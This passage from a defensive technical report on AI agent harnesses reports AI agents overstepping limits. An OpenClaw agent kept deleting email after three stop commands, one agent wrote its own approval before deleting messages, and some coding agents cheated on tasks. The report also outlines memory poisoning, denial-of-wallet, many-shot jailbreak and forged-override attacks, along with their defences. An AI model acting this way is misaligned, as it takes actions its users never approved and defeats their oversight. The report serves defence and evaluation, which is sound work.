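$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} p^i (1-p)^{5-i}$$

With one poisoned entry among 20 candidates and samples of five, $p$ is 25% and the bound $\delta$ is 10.4%. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0%. With only 11 candidates, the bound rises to 41.5%, and Sharma measured a rate of 37.8%.

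The bound holds only if the company knows the largest number of entries an attacker could plant. With three planted entries among 20, the formula gives about 68%. The system also needs five answers to every question and a judge that can reliably recognise a malicious answer. A company with such a judge could use it to check a single answer instead.

### What a memory may authorise

Limits on writing and retrieval reduce the number of harmful memories that reach the model. Three recent designs control the effects of those that still get through.

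The first limit ties a memory item's authority to its source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to obscure the origin of outside text. The agent can rewrite the text as its own note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each item by the channel it arrived through, never by its content. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received such text as input.

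The assistant can use an untrusted value in an important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Each approval works only once. If the address in the assistant's April note came from an email, the assistant could use it only if two such sources, such as the company's contacts and its contract database, both listed it, or if Ana approved that particular message.

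In tests on eight models, rewriting, repetition and false confirmation attacks succeeded 68% of the time, both against an undefended agent and against a filter that judged content. They never succeeded against TMA-NM, which allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. There were 192 attempts for each method, so the true success rate against TMA-NM could still be as high as 2%.

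Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) supplements their merging rule with a check before each tool call. It ranks memory sources by trust, from unknown and external up to user-confirmed and system, and ranks actions by risk. An external memory is enough to permit reading, but sending an email, making a purchase or changing a credential requires a user-confirmed one. The firewall traces each argument in the call back to the memory that supplied it, so a confirmed note about the provider's deadline can't justify using an unconfirmed address.

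No unauthorised high-risk action passed the firewall in the tests, while attacks on undefended agents succeeded up to 100% of the time. However, the test cases made this result likely, because only the legitimate actions carried the confirmation record that the firewall checks for. The tests are better evidence that filters which read the text fail after merging. One such filter let through 52% of attacks in a set based on recorded agent runs.

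Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT is the strictest of these designs. A protected model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted memories. Instead, it gets handles to them, much as the privileged model in the dual-model pattern gets variable names. A separate reader without tools searches the text. To use an untrusted value, the protected model must send it through a gate that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user or a verifier model then accepts or rejects the value.

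Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Action Integrity means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same user input, starting state, schedule and randomness but different untrusted memories:

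$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \implies Beh(\rho_1) = Beh(\rho_2)$$

$DT$ is everything the gate displays and every decision made there, and $Beh$ is everything the protected model does. If $DT$ is the same in both runs, the hidden differences in memory can't change $Beh$.

| System | Guarantee | Assumptions | Reach of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | Untrusted memory can't cause an important action without two trusted confirmations or a fresh approval | Source labels are correct, no two of the confirming sources are compromised, and the approval channel is secure | A program checked every state of a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions; the extension to larger systems is partly by hand |
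| PPMF | Merging can't raise a claim's authority, so outside text alone can't authorise a high-risk call | The platform's records of source, confirmation and risk are correct | A proof sketch |
| PerMIT | Sensitive tools receive only typed or approved values, and hidden memories can't otherwise affect behaviour | Source labels are correct, stored text can't change, the gate displays values faithfully, and approved values deserve trust | The Lean proof checker verified the core for a single user, for interactions of any length |

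TMA-NM, PPMF and PerMIT all depend on correct source labels, but a compromised tool does the most damage under TMA-NM. If a company still labels a compromised payroll system as trusted, TMA-NM allows false values from that system to drive an action. PPMF would still require the user's confirmation for a high-risk call, and PerMIT treats every tool result as untrusted until someone approves it at the gate. None of the three guarantees that memories are accurate. Louck's system lets untrusted memories influence ordinary answers, and Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT refers to a value's origin and authorisation, not its accuracy.

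In practice, most of Ana's cases will depend on her approval. One approval covers a single action in TMA-NM, but in PerMIT it covers a value and a tool indefinitely, regardless of the task or the other arguments. If Ana has approved an outside address for one email and a payroll total for another, an assistant using PerMIT may later email that total to that address without asking. TMA-NM's rule is safer for payroll, but it asks more often, and people who see many requests approve nearly all of them.

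PerMIT's test results also need careful interpretation. Attacks succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time even when the gate approved everything, so the verifier models had to stop very few attacks to reach a zero rate. Working code can also differ from the design that was proved secure. Das and colleagues proved that their block on sending stops the two-session attack, but Jiang and colleagues recorded a 10% success rate against that same policy with the model GLM-5 and two kinds of memory. This should have been impossible if the policy worked as specified.

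PerMIT pools approvals for shared memories, so once enough users have approved an entry for a given tool, others can use it with that tool without a new check. With the reviewer accuracy that Jiang and colleagues assume, a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of passing on each attempt. Adding reviewers helps little if they all make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all use the same verifier model.

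### Expiry, deletion and small stores

Short retention limits how long a harmful memory can act, but it gives no protection before the memory expires. Das and colleagues' attacks worked in the first session after the memory was planted. Ana runs payroll once a month, and any retention period long enough to preserve the provider's deadline until April will also preserve a poisoned address.

Copies can keep harmful content in memory past its original expiry date. In MemoryDojo, agents sometimes acted on a harmful memory and then saved a new note about what they had done. With A-MEM and the tuned attack, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one such copy. If each copy gets a new expiry date, the content may never expire. A new note should inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources.

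Very short memory entries aren't much safer. With Gemini and a list of facts, capping entries at 80 characters left the attack success rate at 85% and cut average success on ordinary tasks from 74% to 59%. Removing memory lowered the attack success rate to 5%, but average success on those tasks was only 18%.

Limiting a memory store to a few entries can make poisoning more effective. In Sharma's tests, a poisoned entry succeeded almost five times as often with about 10 harmless memories as with 20, and harmless history also weakened the attacks in MemoryDojo. When a company deletes old, harmless notes, fewer entries compete with any recent poisoned ones, which become easier to retrieve.

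How long a memory is kept should therefore depend on its source. The harness could keep a note from an outside email until the task is finished and keep Ana's own instructions until she changes them. A single 30-day limit would delete her rule about emailing outsiders along with the attacker's note.

Age is also a poor guide to whether a fact is still correct. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added memories did worse than agents with no memories. Revoking the contradicted entries kept their accuracy up. But revocation needs its own authority check, or a stranger's email could delete a true memory by contradicting it. For example, an outside message that gives a new address for the provider should be able to flag the old address for review but not replace it.

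To delete a memory completely, the harness has to find everything derived from it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording, at every merge, which entries were combined, what authority the result has and which entries it replaced. With that record, an administrator who discovers a malicious email can trace and remove every note that came from it. Otherwise, the administrator has to search for rewritten copies by their wording, or clear the store and lose the useful memories too. Changing the signing key in Sharma's system has the same effect as clearing the store, because it invalidates every older memory at once.

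## Token budgets, truncation and compaction

A harness can leave an old memory out of the prompt, but it can't easily leave out the current conversation, which grows with every message and tool result. The harness therefore needs limits on how much text the model reads and writes, and a way to shorten the history when it gets too long. Shortening the history is riskier than setting limits, because it can remove text such as Ana's rule about emailing outsiders.

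### Limits on size and spending

Without limits, attackers can overload an assistant until nobody else can use it, run up the company's bill, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of LLM security risks, recommends caps on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts and limits on queued actions. This risk ranked tenth in 2025 and ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

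Costs can rise surprisingly fast because a harness usually sends the whole history with every model call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the starting prompt has $P$ tokens and each tool result adds $T$ more, then $N$ model calls process this many tokens of input:

$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}T$$

With a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each, 10 calls process a total of 95,000 input tokens and 100 calls process 5.45 million, about 57 times as many. Prompt caching lowers the price of each repeated token, but the total number of tokens still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

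An attacker can exploit this by taking over a tool that the company already uses, such as a document service, and padding each result with text that prompts the agent to request another page. This is called a denial-of-wallet attack. In one of 243 test sessions on six families of models, Zhang and colleagues found that the model processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call contained. That ratio is high for any long session, so price is a more useful measure. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. A company would hardly notice that cost unless the attack were repeated thousands of times.

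Capping the length of each reply doesn't limit an agent's total output over many calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set a cap of 16,384 tokens and connected agents to a malicious tool server that drew them into many long calls. In the worst case, average output per question rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The agents still completed nearly all their tasks, so a user would see a correct answer and no sign of the attack. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) counts such an attack as successful even when the agent finishes its job, because the harm is the wasted money.

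A harness therefore needs limits on whole tasks as well as on single calls.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input size per request | Very long prompts | Text spread over many requests |
| Output per call | One endless reply | Many long replies in a row |
| Size of a tool result | One result filling the context window | Many smaller results |
| Calls per task | Endless loops | A few very expensive calls |
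| Requests per user | One person flooding the service | An outsider's email that creates work under Ana's name |
| Spending per task and per user | Runaway cost | An attacker who uses up the budget to stop the task |

When a task's costs run out of control, the spending cap interrupts it, which is usually better than paying the bill. Giving each task its own budget also stops one hostile email from using up everyone's allowance.

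Zhang and colleagues built a defence that checks four quantities before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of chained calls and the total spent. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed. In a separate live test, it blocked 10 of 10 attack sessions and let 20 of 20 ordinary tasks finish. None of the attacks adapted to the limits, though. A patient attacker could keep prompt size and growth just below their limits, but the cap on total spending would still bound the loss.

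These checks belong in the harness because tool servers rarely have them. Zhang and colleagues found that only 17 of 95 randomly sampled public MCP projects had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and only one project limited cost.

### Attacks that need a long prompt

Input limits also restrict jailbreaks that depend on length. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker fills a prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then adds a real one. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, and long context windows can hold far more examples. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) lists the attack among those that succeeded against Anthropic's Claude models, and warns that long windows also allow attacks spread over many turns. Limiting the length of each message doesn't stop these multi-turn attacks, so the harness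 has to count tokens across the whole conversation.

Many-shot jailbreaking is now mostly of historical interest. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards have pushed attackers towards more complex methods, the best of which evades deployed classifiers almost perfectly. An input cap is still worth having, since few of Ana's colleagues need to paste in a whole book, but it blocks only one family of jailbreaks.

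### Three ways to shorten a history

A long history is expensive and eventually exceeds the context window. It can also make the model less accurate well before then. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% in long contexts, even when all the relevant information was present. Some harnesses shorten the history only when the window is 90% to 95% full, while others start after as few as 5,000 tokens.

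| Method | What the harness removes | Ana's rule, if she gave it early on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping old turns (truncation) | The oldest messages | Gone | Early facts and instructions disappear |
| Masking tool results | Old tool output, leaving a placeholder | Still there | The agent loses facts it read but didn't write down |
| Compaction | The older history, leaving a summary | Depends on the summary | Nobody knows in advance what the summary will omit |

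Truncation takes little compute and is predictable, but it removes the opening instructions first. A variant keeps the first turn as well as the latest ones. That would keep a rule Ana gave at the start of the chat but not one she added halfway through.

Masking keeps everything Ana wrote and the name and arguments of each tool call. It also removes old text from strangers, which is good for security, but some tasks need that text. Zhang and colleagues designed 12 tasks that depended on earlier tool results and ran them with two providers. When the harness removed the old results, the agent completed only 2 tasks with each provider. When ordinary code replaced them with short factual summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. On another set of tasks, keeping every result in full cost 21% to 36% more than removing or summarising them.

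Masking alone can't keep a very long session within the window because messages still accumulate, but compaction can, by summarizing them. The harness pauses the agent while a model, often the one the agent already uses, writes the summary.

Compaction works well for completing tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tried five methods on long research and programming tasks, and none consistently beat the default of letting the agent summarise its own work. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Methods that discarded more, such as having a smaller model write the summary, lowered some models' scores by up to 20 percentage points on one benchmark.

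Developers now train models to write better summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write summaries and complete tasks together, which raised its score on a coding benchmark by 6.6 points, to 66.4%. If the training tasks don't test a rule like Ana's, a summary that omits the rule scores as well as one that keeps it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, let the open-source assistant OpenClaw look through her email. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue recalls asking it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot shows that Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes and it kept going. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to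 her Mac mini.

Yue blamed compaction, writing that "my real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. This is plausible, but the screenshot shows only the commands and Yue's messages, so confirming it would require the compaction summary. Compaction also doesn't explain why the later messages failed to stop the agent, since they were recent. A stop button should halt the harness directly instead of sending the model more text.

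In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent had 460 emails to review, an instruction to wait for approval, and a delete tool with no approval check. The researchers compacted 20 sessions and continued each one five times with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

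The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. The 100 continuations shared only 20 summaries, so the 30% figure is rough. Still, the experiment shows an agent can fail in the way Yue described.

Restating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of failures from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was the main problem, but the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it was in the context. In one of the remaining failures, it wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

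### Governance Decay

The most detailed test of this failure is Chen's *Governance Decay* (June 2026). It uses nine tasks in which an agent receives a rule, does a long stretch of harmless work and then gets a request that would break the rule. Code, rather than a model, checks the agent's final tool call to determine whether it obeyed. Chen ran each task three times for each combination of seven models and seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

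No model broke the rule when it was in the full history, but after one compaction the models broke it 30% of the time. Models that were never given the rule broke it 47% of the time, so compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 had the highest violation rate, at 59%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash broke the rule 4% of the time and GLM-5.1 never did. In a larger run on five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

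A separate model checked whether the rule survived in shortened contexts from five of the models, including some from sessions under attack. The agent broke the rule in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it was still there.

Summaries that lose rules could also be worse in other ways, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never broke it after Chen restored it to the same summary. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule when given a long, uncompacted history, so length didn't cause the violations.

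Chen then had each of three models continue from its own summaries and from those written by the other two. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe earlier because it wrote good summaries, but it broke the rule more than half the time when given a summary from DeepSeek. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. This is a little too strong, because Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Still, a company that tests an agent with one summariser and deploys it with another is deploying an untested combination.

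The increase in violations also varied by the kind of rule, from 50 points for rules specific to an organisation to only 6 for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Training already discourages breaking those norms, so a model may refuse to do so even after the written rule is gone. Ana's rule has no such support from training. In the task closest to hers, which banned emailing outside the company, violations rose by 62 points.

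When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. In a comparison of methods, truncation that kept only recent turns had a violation rate of 38%, against 26% for summarising. Keeping the first turn as well brought violations to zero, but only because the benchmark put the rule in that turn.

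A hostile document or tool result can also make compaction drop the rule, either by crowding it out of the summary or by steering the summariser into omitting it. Chen's basic attacks did no more damage overall than ordinary compaction across the seven models, but they affected some models that had otherwise kept the rule. After a search for more effective wording, attacks on three models succeeded 65% to 100% of the time. Ordinary injection defences may miss these attacks because they add no forbidden command to the agent's task.

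### Which instructions disappear

The nine tasks in Governance Decay are short and artificial, and Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the summaries. Two later studies used longer histories, and their loss rates differ greatly.

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced CONPACT, a test that inserts one of 15 user instructions into a history of about 100,000 tokens and checks whether the instruction survives compaction. The histories cover ordinary chat, tool use and online research. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of them in research sessions but 6.7% in chats.

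The chats were an especially hard test because each one joined about 128 separate conversations. The summaries were also only about 1/182 of the original length. But the methods also lost instructions that the researchers hadn't inserted. Of 126 instructions already present in real programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Users can improve the odds a little that an instruction survives compaction. With gpt-oss-120b and tool-use histories, 36% of instructions survived when they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Marking an instruction as important or repeating it also helped, up to a point. These methods don't help Ana much because she can't know when the next compaction will happen.

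Salle and colleagues got a much better result in October 2026. They collected 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and 81% survived the next compaction. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

A likely reason is that the agent can reread its files and find traces of a half-built feature, but not of an instruction like "Ask me before each commit." A summary can also omit this instruction and still support the next step. The same applies to Ana's rule.

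These losses accumulate with repeated compaction. In another test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth omitted about two, and the thirtieth omitted nearly all of them, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to include lasting constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before their first compaction, so this test doesn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

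### Keeping rules out of the summariser's hands

Asking the summariser to keep every standing instruction helps, but not enough. On the chat histories, Wang and colleagues found that this raised the instructions' survival rate from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. It is safer to store the instructions outside the text that gets compacted.

The simplest place to keep a rule is the system prompt, which many harnesses preserve during compaction. When Chen put a rule there, compaction caused no increase in violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory and 33 when it was a tool result. The system prompt suits company policy, which the deployer writes in advance. Ana can't edit the system prompt, but the harness could offer a settings page for her standing rules and add those rules to the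 prompt.

Pinning covers rules that arrive during a conversation. The harness copies each rule into a protected store, adds it back word for word after every compaction and checks that it is still there. In Chen's main tests, this cut violations to zero on all seven models, even under the basic attacks, and the pinned text took up only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule sat in the full history. A prompt that marked outside text as untrusted didn't help, because it couldn't restore a rule that was already gone.

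Despite pinning, violations rose from 0% to 17% when recent text was forged to look like an operator message cancelling the pinned rules. Adding a note that conversation text could not override the rules reduced violations only to 10%. Real and forged policy changes reach the model as similar text, so Chen recommends a separate channel for genuine updates. For example, a harness could accept changes only from a settings page that requires a login.

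The system also needs a way to decide which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and copies lasting instructions into a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The method kept 90% to 95% of instructions in the three settings, and models then followed them 93% to 96% of the time. It took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

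Because the extractor takes rules only from the user's messages, a tool result can't add one unless Ana pastes it into the chat. But the extractor was weakest on rules about what the agent may do, such as waiting for approval. It missed about 12% of these, and they are often the rules with the most serious consequences. As described, it also only adds rules, so a harness would need a way to remove one when Ana changes her mind. Ideally, the harness would also show her the list so she can correct it.

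### Ana's rule through a compaction

Suppose Ana starts a chat by giving the assistant her rule about emailing outsiders. She then asks it to answer 60 queries from the pension provider. After it drafts 40 replies for her to review, the chat history reaches the limit.

Without pinning, the summary might give the goal as answering the provider's queries about March contributions, with 40 replies done and 20 remaining. This is accurate enough to continue the work, but it omits Ana's rule, and "done" doesn't show that the 40 replies are only drafts. When Ana writes "carry on", the assistant may send the other 20, and perhaps the drafts as well.

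With pinning, the harness saved Ana's sentence when she wrote it and now places it below the same summary. The assistant reads "carry on" together with the rule and will probably return to drafting. Pinning restores only the rule, so the assistant still can't tell from the summary which replies Ana has approved. And if one of the remaining emails contains a forged notice that the company no longer requires approval, the assistant may treat it as true.

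The recipient check in the harness stops any unapproved email in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on the summary. Pinning is still useful, because an assistant with the rule in its context asks Ana first instead of attempting an email that would be blocked. Pinning is the main protection against compaction for instructions that code can't check, such as "don't promise the provider anything we may not deliver".

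## How one layer can weaken another

Pinning and the recipient check work well together because they fail for different reasons. But two layers can miss the same attacks, and one layer can destroy information that another needs.

### The arithmetic of stacked filters

Suppose every outside email has to pass three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the usual rule for layered defences, which is to multiply the miss rates if the filters fail independently:

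$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the stack misses 0.1% of attacks. But if 5% of attacks defeat all three filters, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples, the stack misses about 5%, or 50 times as many. Testing the filters one at a time doesn't reveal this problem, because each can still miss 10% on its own.

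For two filters with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that both miss:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if the correlation $\rho$ between their mistakes is 0, and 5.5% if it is 0.5.

If a stack misses each attack with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. An attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance against a stack that misses 0.1% of attacks, but only 14 against one that misses 5%. An attacker who finds a weakness the layers share can also keep using it until somebody notices.

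False alarms also add up when any filter can block an email, because a harmless email has to pass them all. If three filters each block 1% of harmless mail and their errors are independent, together they block almost 3%. For 10,000 harmless emails a day, that is about 300 false alarms, compared with 100 for a single filter.

Alarms from the filters can weaken the human review behind them. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1% of the agent runs were rogue. A model-based judge caught 95.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good runs, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% of the rogue runs but wrongly flagged 78% of the good ones, so 91% of its alerts were false. Rogue runs should be much rarer in an ordinary office, so even the judge's alerts would be mostly false there.

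### How much real layers overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different gates miss the same actions, using 1,119 proposed agent actions that included 560 dangerous ones a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions missed 5.2% when combined, though they would have missed about 1.1% if their errors were independent. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but combined with one of those judges they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

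Choosing a judge from another company didn't help much. A DeepSeek model shared mistakes with the other judges about as often as they did with one another. A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. At a company whose reviewers approve nearly everything, the actual miss rate is probably closer to 9.8%.

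These results favour pairing code with a model over pairing two models. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates, so the results don't show that the pair would withstand a determined attacker. The patterns weren't designed for cloud and infrastructure tasks, and they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set made up mostly of those tasks. On another team's dataset, the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

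Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven jailbreak defences around the open-weight model Vicuna-7B with adaptive attacks. The strongest defence, a guard model, let through 3% of attacks by itself, and all seven together let through 2%. But the combination also refused 83% of harmless requests. The guard model let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts.

The separate test results for the six layers other than the guard model implied that 47% of attacks would get past them. When the researchers attacked the assembled stack, 57% got through. The full stack also refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no layer had refused on its own. Some layers rewrote the prompt or changed how the model replied, so later layers judged different text than they had in their separate tests. Vicuna is old and weakly protected, and the percentages won't carry over to current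 models. But any harness in which one layer changes another's input can have the same problem.

### Summaries that lose or spread labels

Suppose the assistant opens a very long report from the pension provider. The injection filter finds nothing wrong, and the access token permits the download. But the report fills the context window and triggers compaction, which can remove Ana's rule even if the report contains nothing malicious. In Chen's compaction tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke its rule in 5 of 27 runs when bulk data forced the compaction and in 1 of 27 after ordinary compaction, though most other models did no worse with bulk data. Capping the size of tool results can save money, and it also gives Ana's instructions a better chance of surviving.

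The summary causes a second problem because it mixes text from Ana, the company and the provider. If the harness drops the provenance labels, the provider's claims can later be mistaken for Ana's. If the harness instead gives the whole summary the label of its least trusted source, one outside report makes everything in it untrusted, including Ana's request.

Shah and Kathrotia list several solutions. The harness can summarise trusted and untrusted messages separately, label each claim, replace old tool results with placeholders, or keep untrusted text in variables. Separate summaries are probably the easiest to build, but neither summary can link Ana's question to the provider's answer.

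When a model summarises memories, it can lose the labels that show where they came from, and a later filter can't restore them. Xu and colleagues, who built the memory firewall PPMF, tried filtering memories by source after this step. On one set of cases, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time with or without the filter.

Labels must also be complete and genuine. PPMF treats a memory without a source as untrusted. When 20% of the source records were missing, PPMF still blocked every attack, but legitimate actions succeeded only 81.4% of the time. When 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The harness should therefore attach the label itself when a tool returns a result.

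### Filters that read different text

An injection filter can protect the model only from text it has read. If the filter reads only the first 500 words of a web page and the model reads the whole page, an attacker can put the instruction at the end. A text filter also misses words inside a screenshot. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents that operate a screen clicked on hostile pop-ups in most trials.

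One good defence can weaken another when they run in the wrong order. If the filter runs after spotlighting has encoded an email, it may receive only a string of meaningless characters. The filter should run before spotlighting but after the harness has unpacked any attachments.

The harness can detect most mismatches with a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. It records the hash of the text the filter approved and compares it with the hash of the text about to enter the prompt. If the hashes differ, the harness sends the text back to the filter. For spotlighting, it compares the hashes just before encoding.

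A filter with a small context window has to check all of a long page in pieces, and each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it will flag about 18% of harmless pages that have 20 pieces. The pieces should also overlap, or an attacker can split an instruction across a boundary.

Gates on tool calls can also have too little information. The ones Yang tested read only the proposed action, so they can't distinguish between an email address from the company's contacts and one from a stranger's web page.

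### Revoked access and leftover copies

After Ana moves to marketing, salaries may remain in her old chats and in summaries, memory notes and cached answers. To enforce the change everywhere, the harness has to track which records each copy came from and check Ana's current permissions each time it reads a copy.

Memory systems often fail at a simpler version of this task. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five of them old company policies and the policies that replaced them. One old policy let a single person transfer up to $1 million. None of the five systems enforced the replacement in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded that the old policy had ended. In other cases it recorded this but either didn't pass it to the application or returned the old policy anyway.

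Two memory systems returned both the old and new policies, and always ranked the old one higher. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Provenance labels don't help, because the old policy did come from the company. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks, when the agent reads a record, whether that record is still valid. The guard works if the memory system shows which records are out of date, or if the old and new records plainly contradict each other.

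A list of current permissions isn't enough to handle revocation. Suppose Ana has given Ben access to a project budget, and the finance director may or may not have given him access too. Ben's current permissions look the same in both cases, but if the company revokes Ana's access and everything that depends on it, Ben should keep his only if the director also granted it.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that the number of such hidden differences can grow very quickly. With $N$ people and agents below the owner, there can be at least

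$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

situations in which everybody's current access is the same but some future decision differs. With ten people and agents, that is $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. Keeping track of them takes only 45 yes-or-no facts, which is trivial for a database. A summary in the prompt can easily omit the one that matters.

The researchers also tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases, each with identical current permissions but opposite correct answers. With only a short extract of the history, the models got both answers right in at most 2 pairs. When the harness also supplied the correct decision from a trusted ledger, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. Because errors remained even with the correct decision in the prompt, code should enforce the ledger's decision before the tool runs.

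### One approval, several payments

Suppose Ana approves a payment of £500. The bank makes the payment, but its confirmation gets lost, so the assistant tries again. If the harness issues a new single-use access token for each request, the second request also passes the token check and the company pays twice, even though the check and the retry feature both worked as designed.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem in 10,152 agent runs with three model families. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Progent checks whether a call is permitted, and the repeated calls still were, so it allowed all of them.

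A ledger can fix this by counting uses of the approval instead of uses of the access token. Each entry combines the exact action with the time Ana approved it. Before the payment, the harness marks the entry as in progress and gives the bank a fixed reference number. A retry finds the same entry and sends the same number, so the bank returns the first result instead of paying again. The ledger prevented every duplicate in the tests and took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

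It works only if the bank recognises repeated reference numbers. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether the lost payment went through, and the harness should stop and refer the payment to a person. The ledger must also match different forms of the same request, such as "£500" and "500.00 GBP". Rules written for each tool cut the share of repeats that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### One failure from start to finish

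Shah and Kathrotia describe a chain of five failures that could easily happen to Ana's assistant. Suppose the company has an injection filter, sound access tokens and an undo button, but no code that checks recipients.

1. In March, Ana asks the assistant to read a page on the pension provider's website. An attacker has added a sentence saying that payroll documents now go to a new address. The sentence contains no command, and the filter passes it. The harness should record the page's source, its hash and an untrusted label, which the later checks can use.
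2. The page is long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omits Ana's rule about emailing outsiders. If the harness had pinned the rule when she wrote it, a simple text comparison would show that it was missing, and the harness could put it back.
3. The assistant saves a note in shared memory that payroll documents go to the new address. The note doesn't mention the web page. A check on memory writes would copy the page's untrusted label to the note and keep it out of the shared store.
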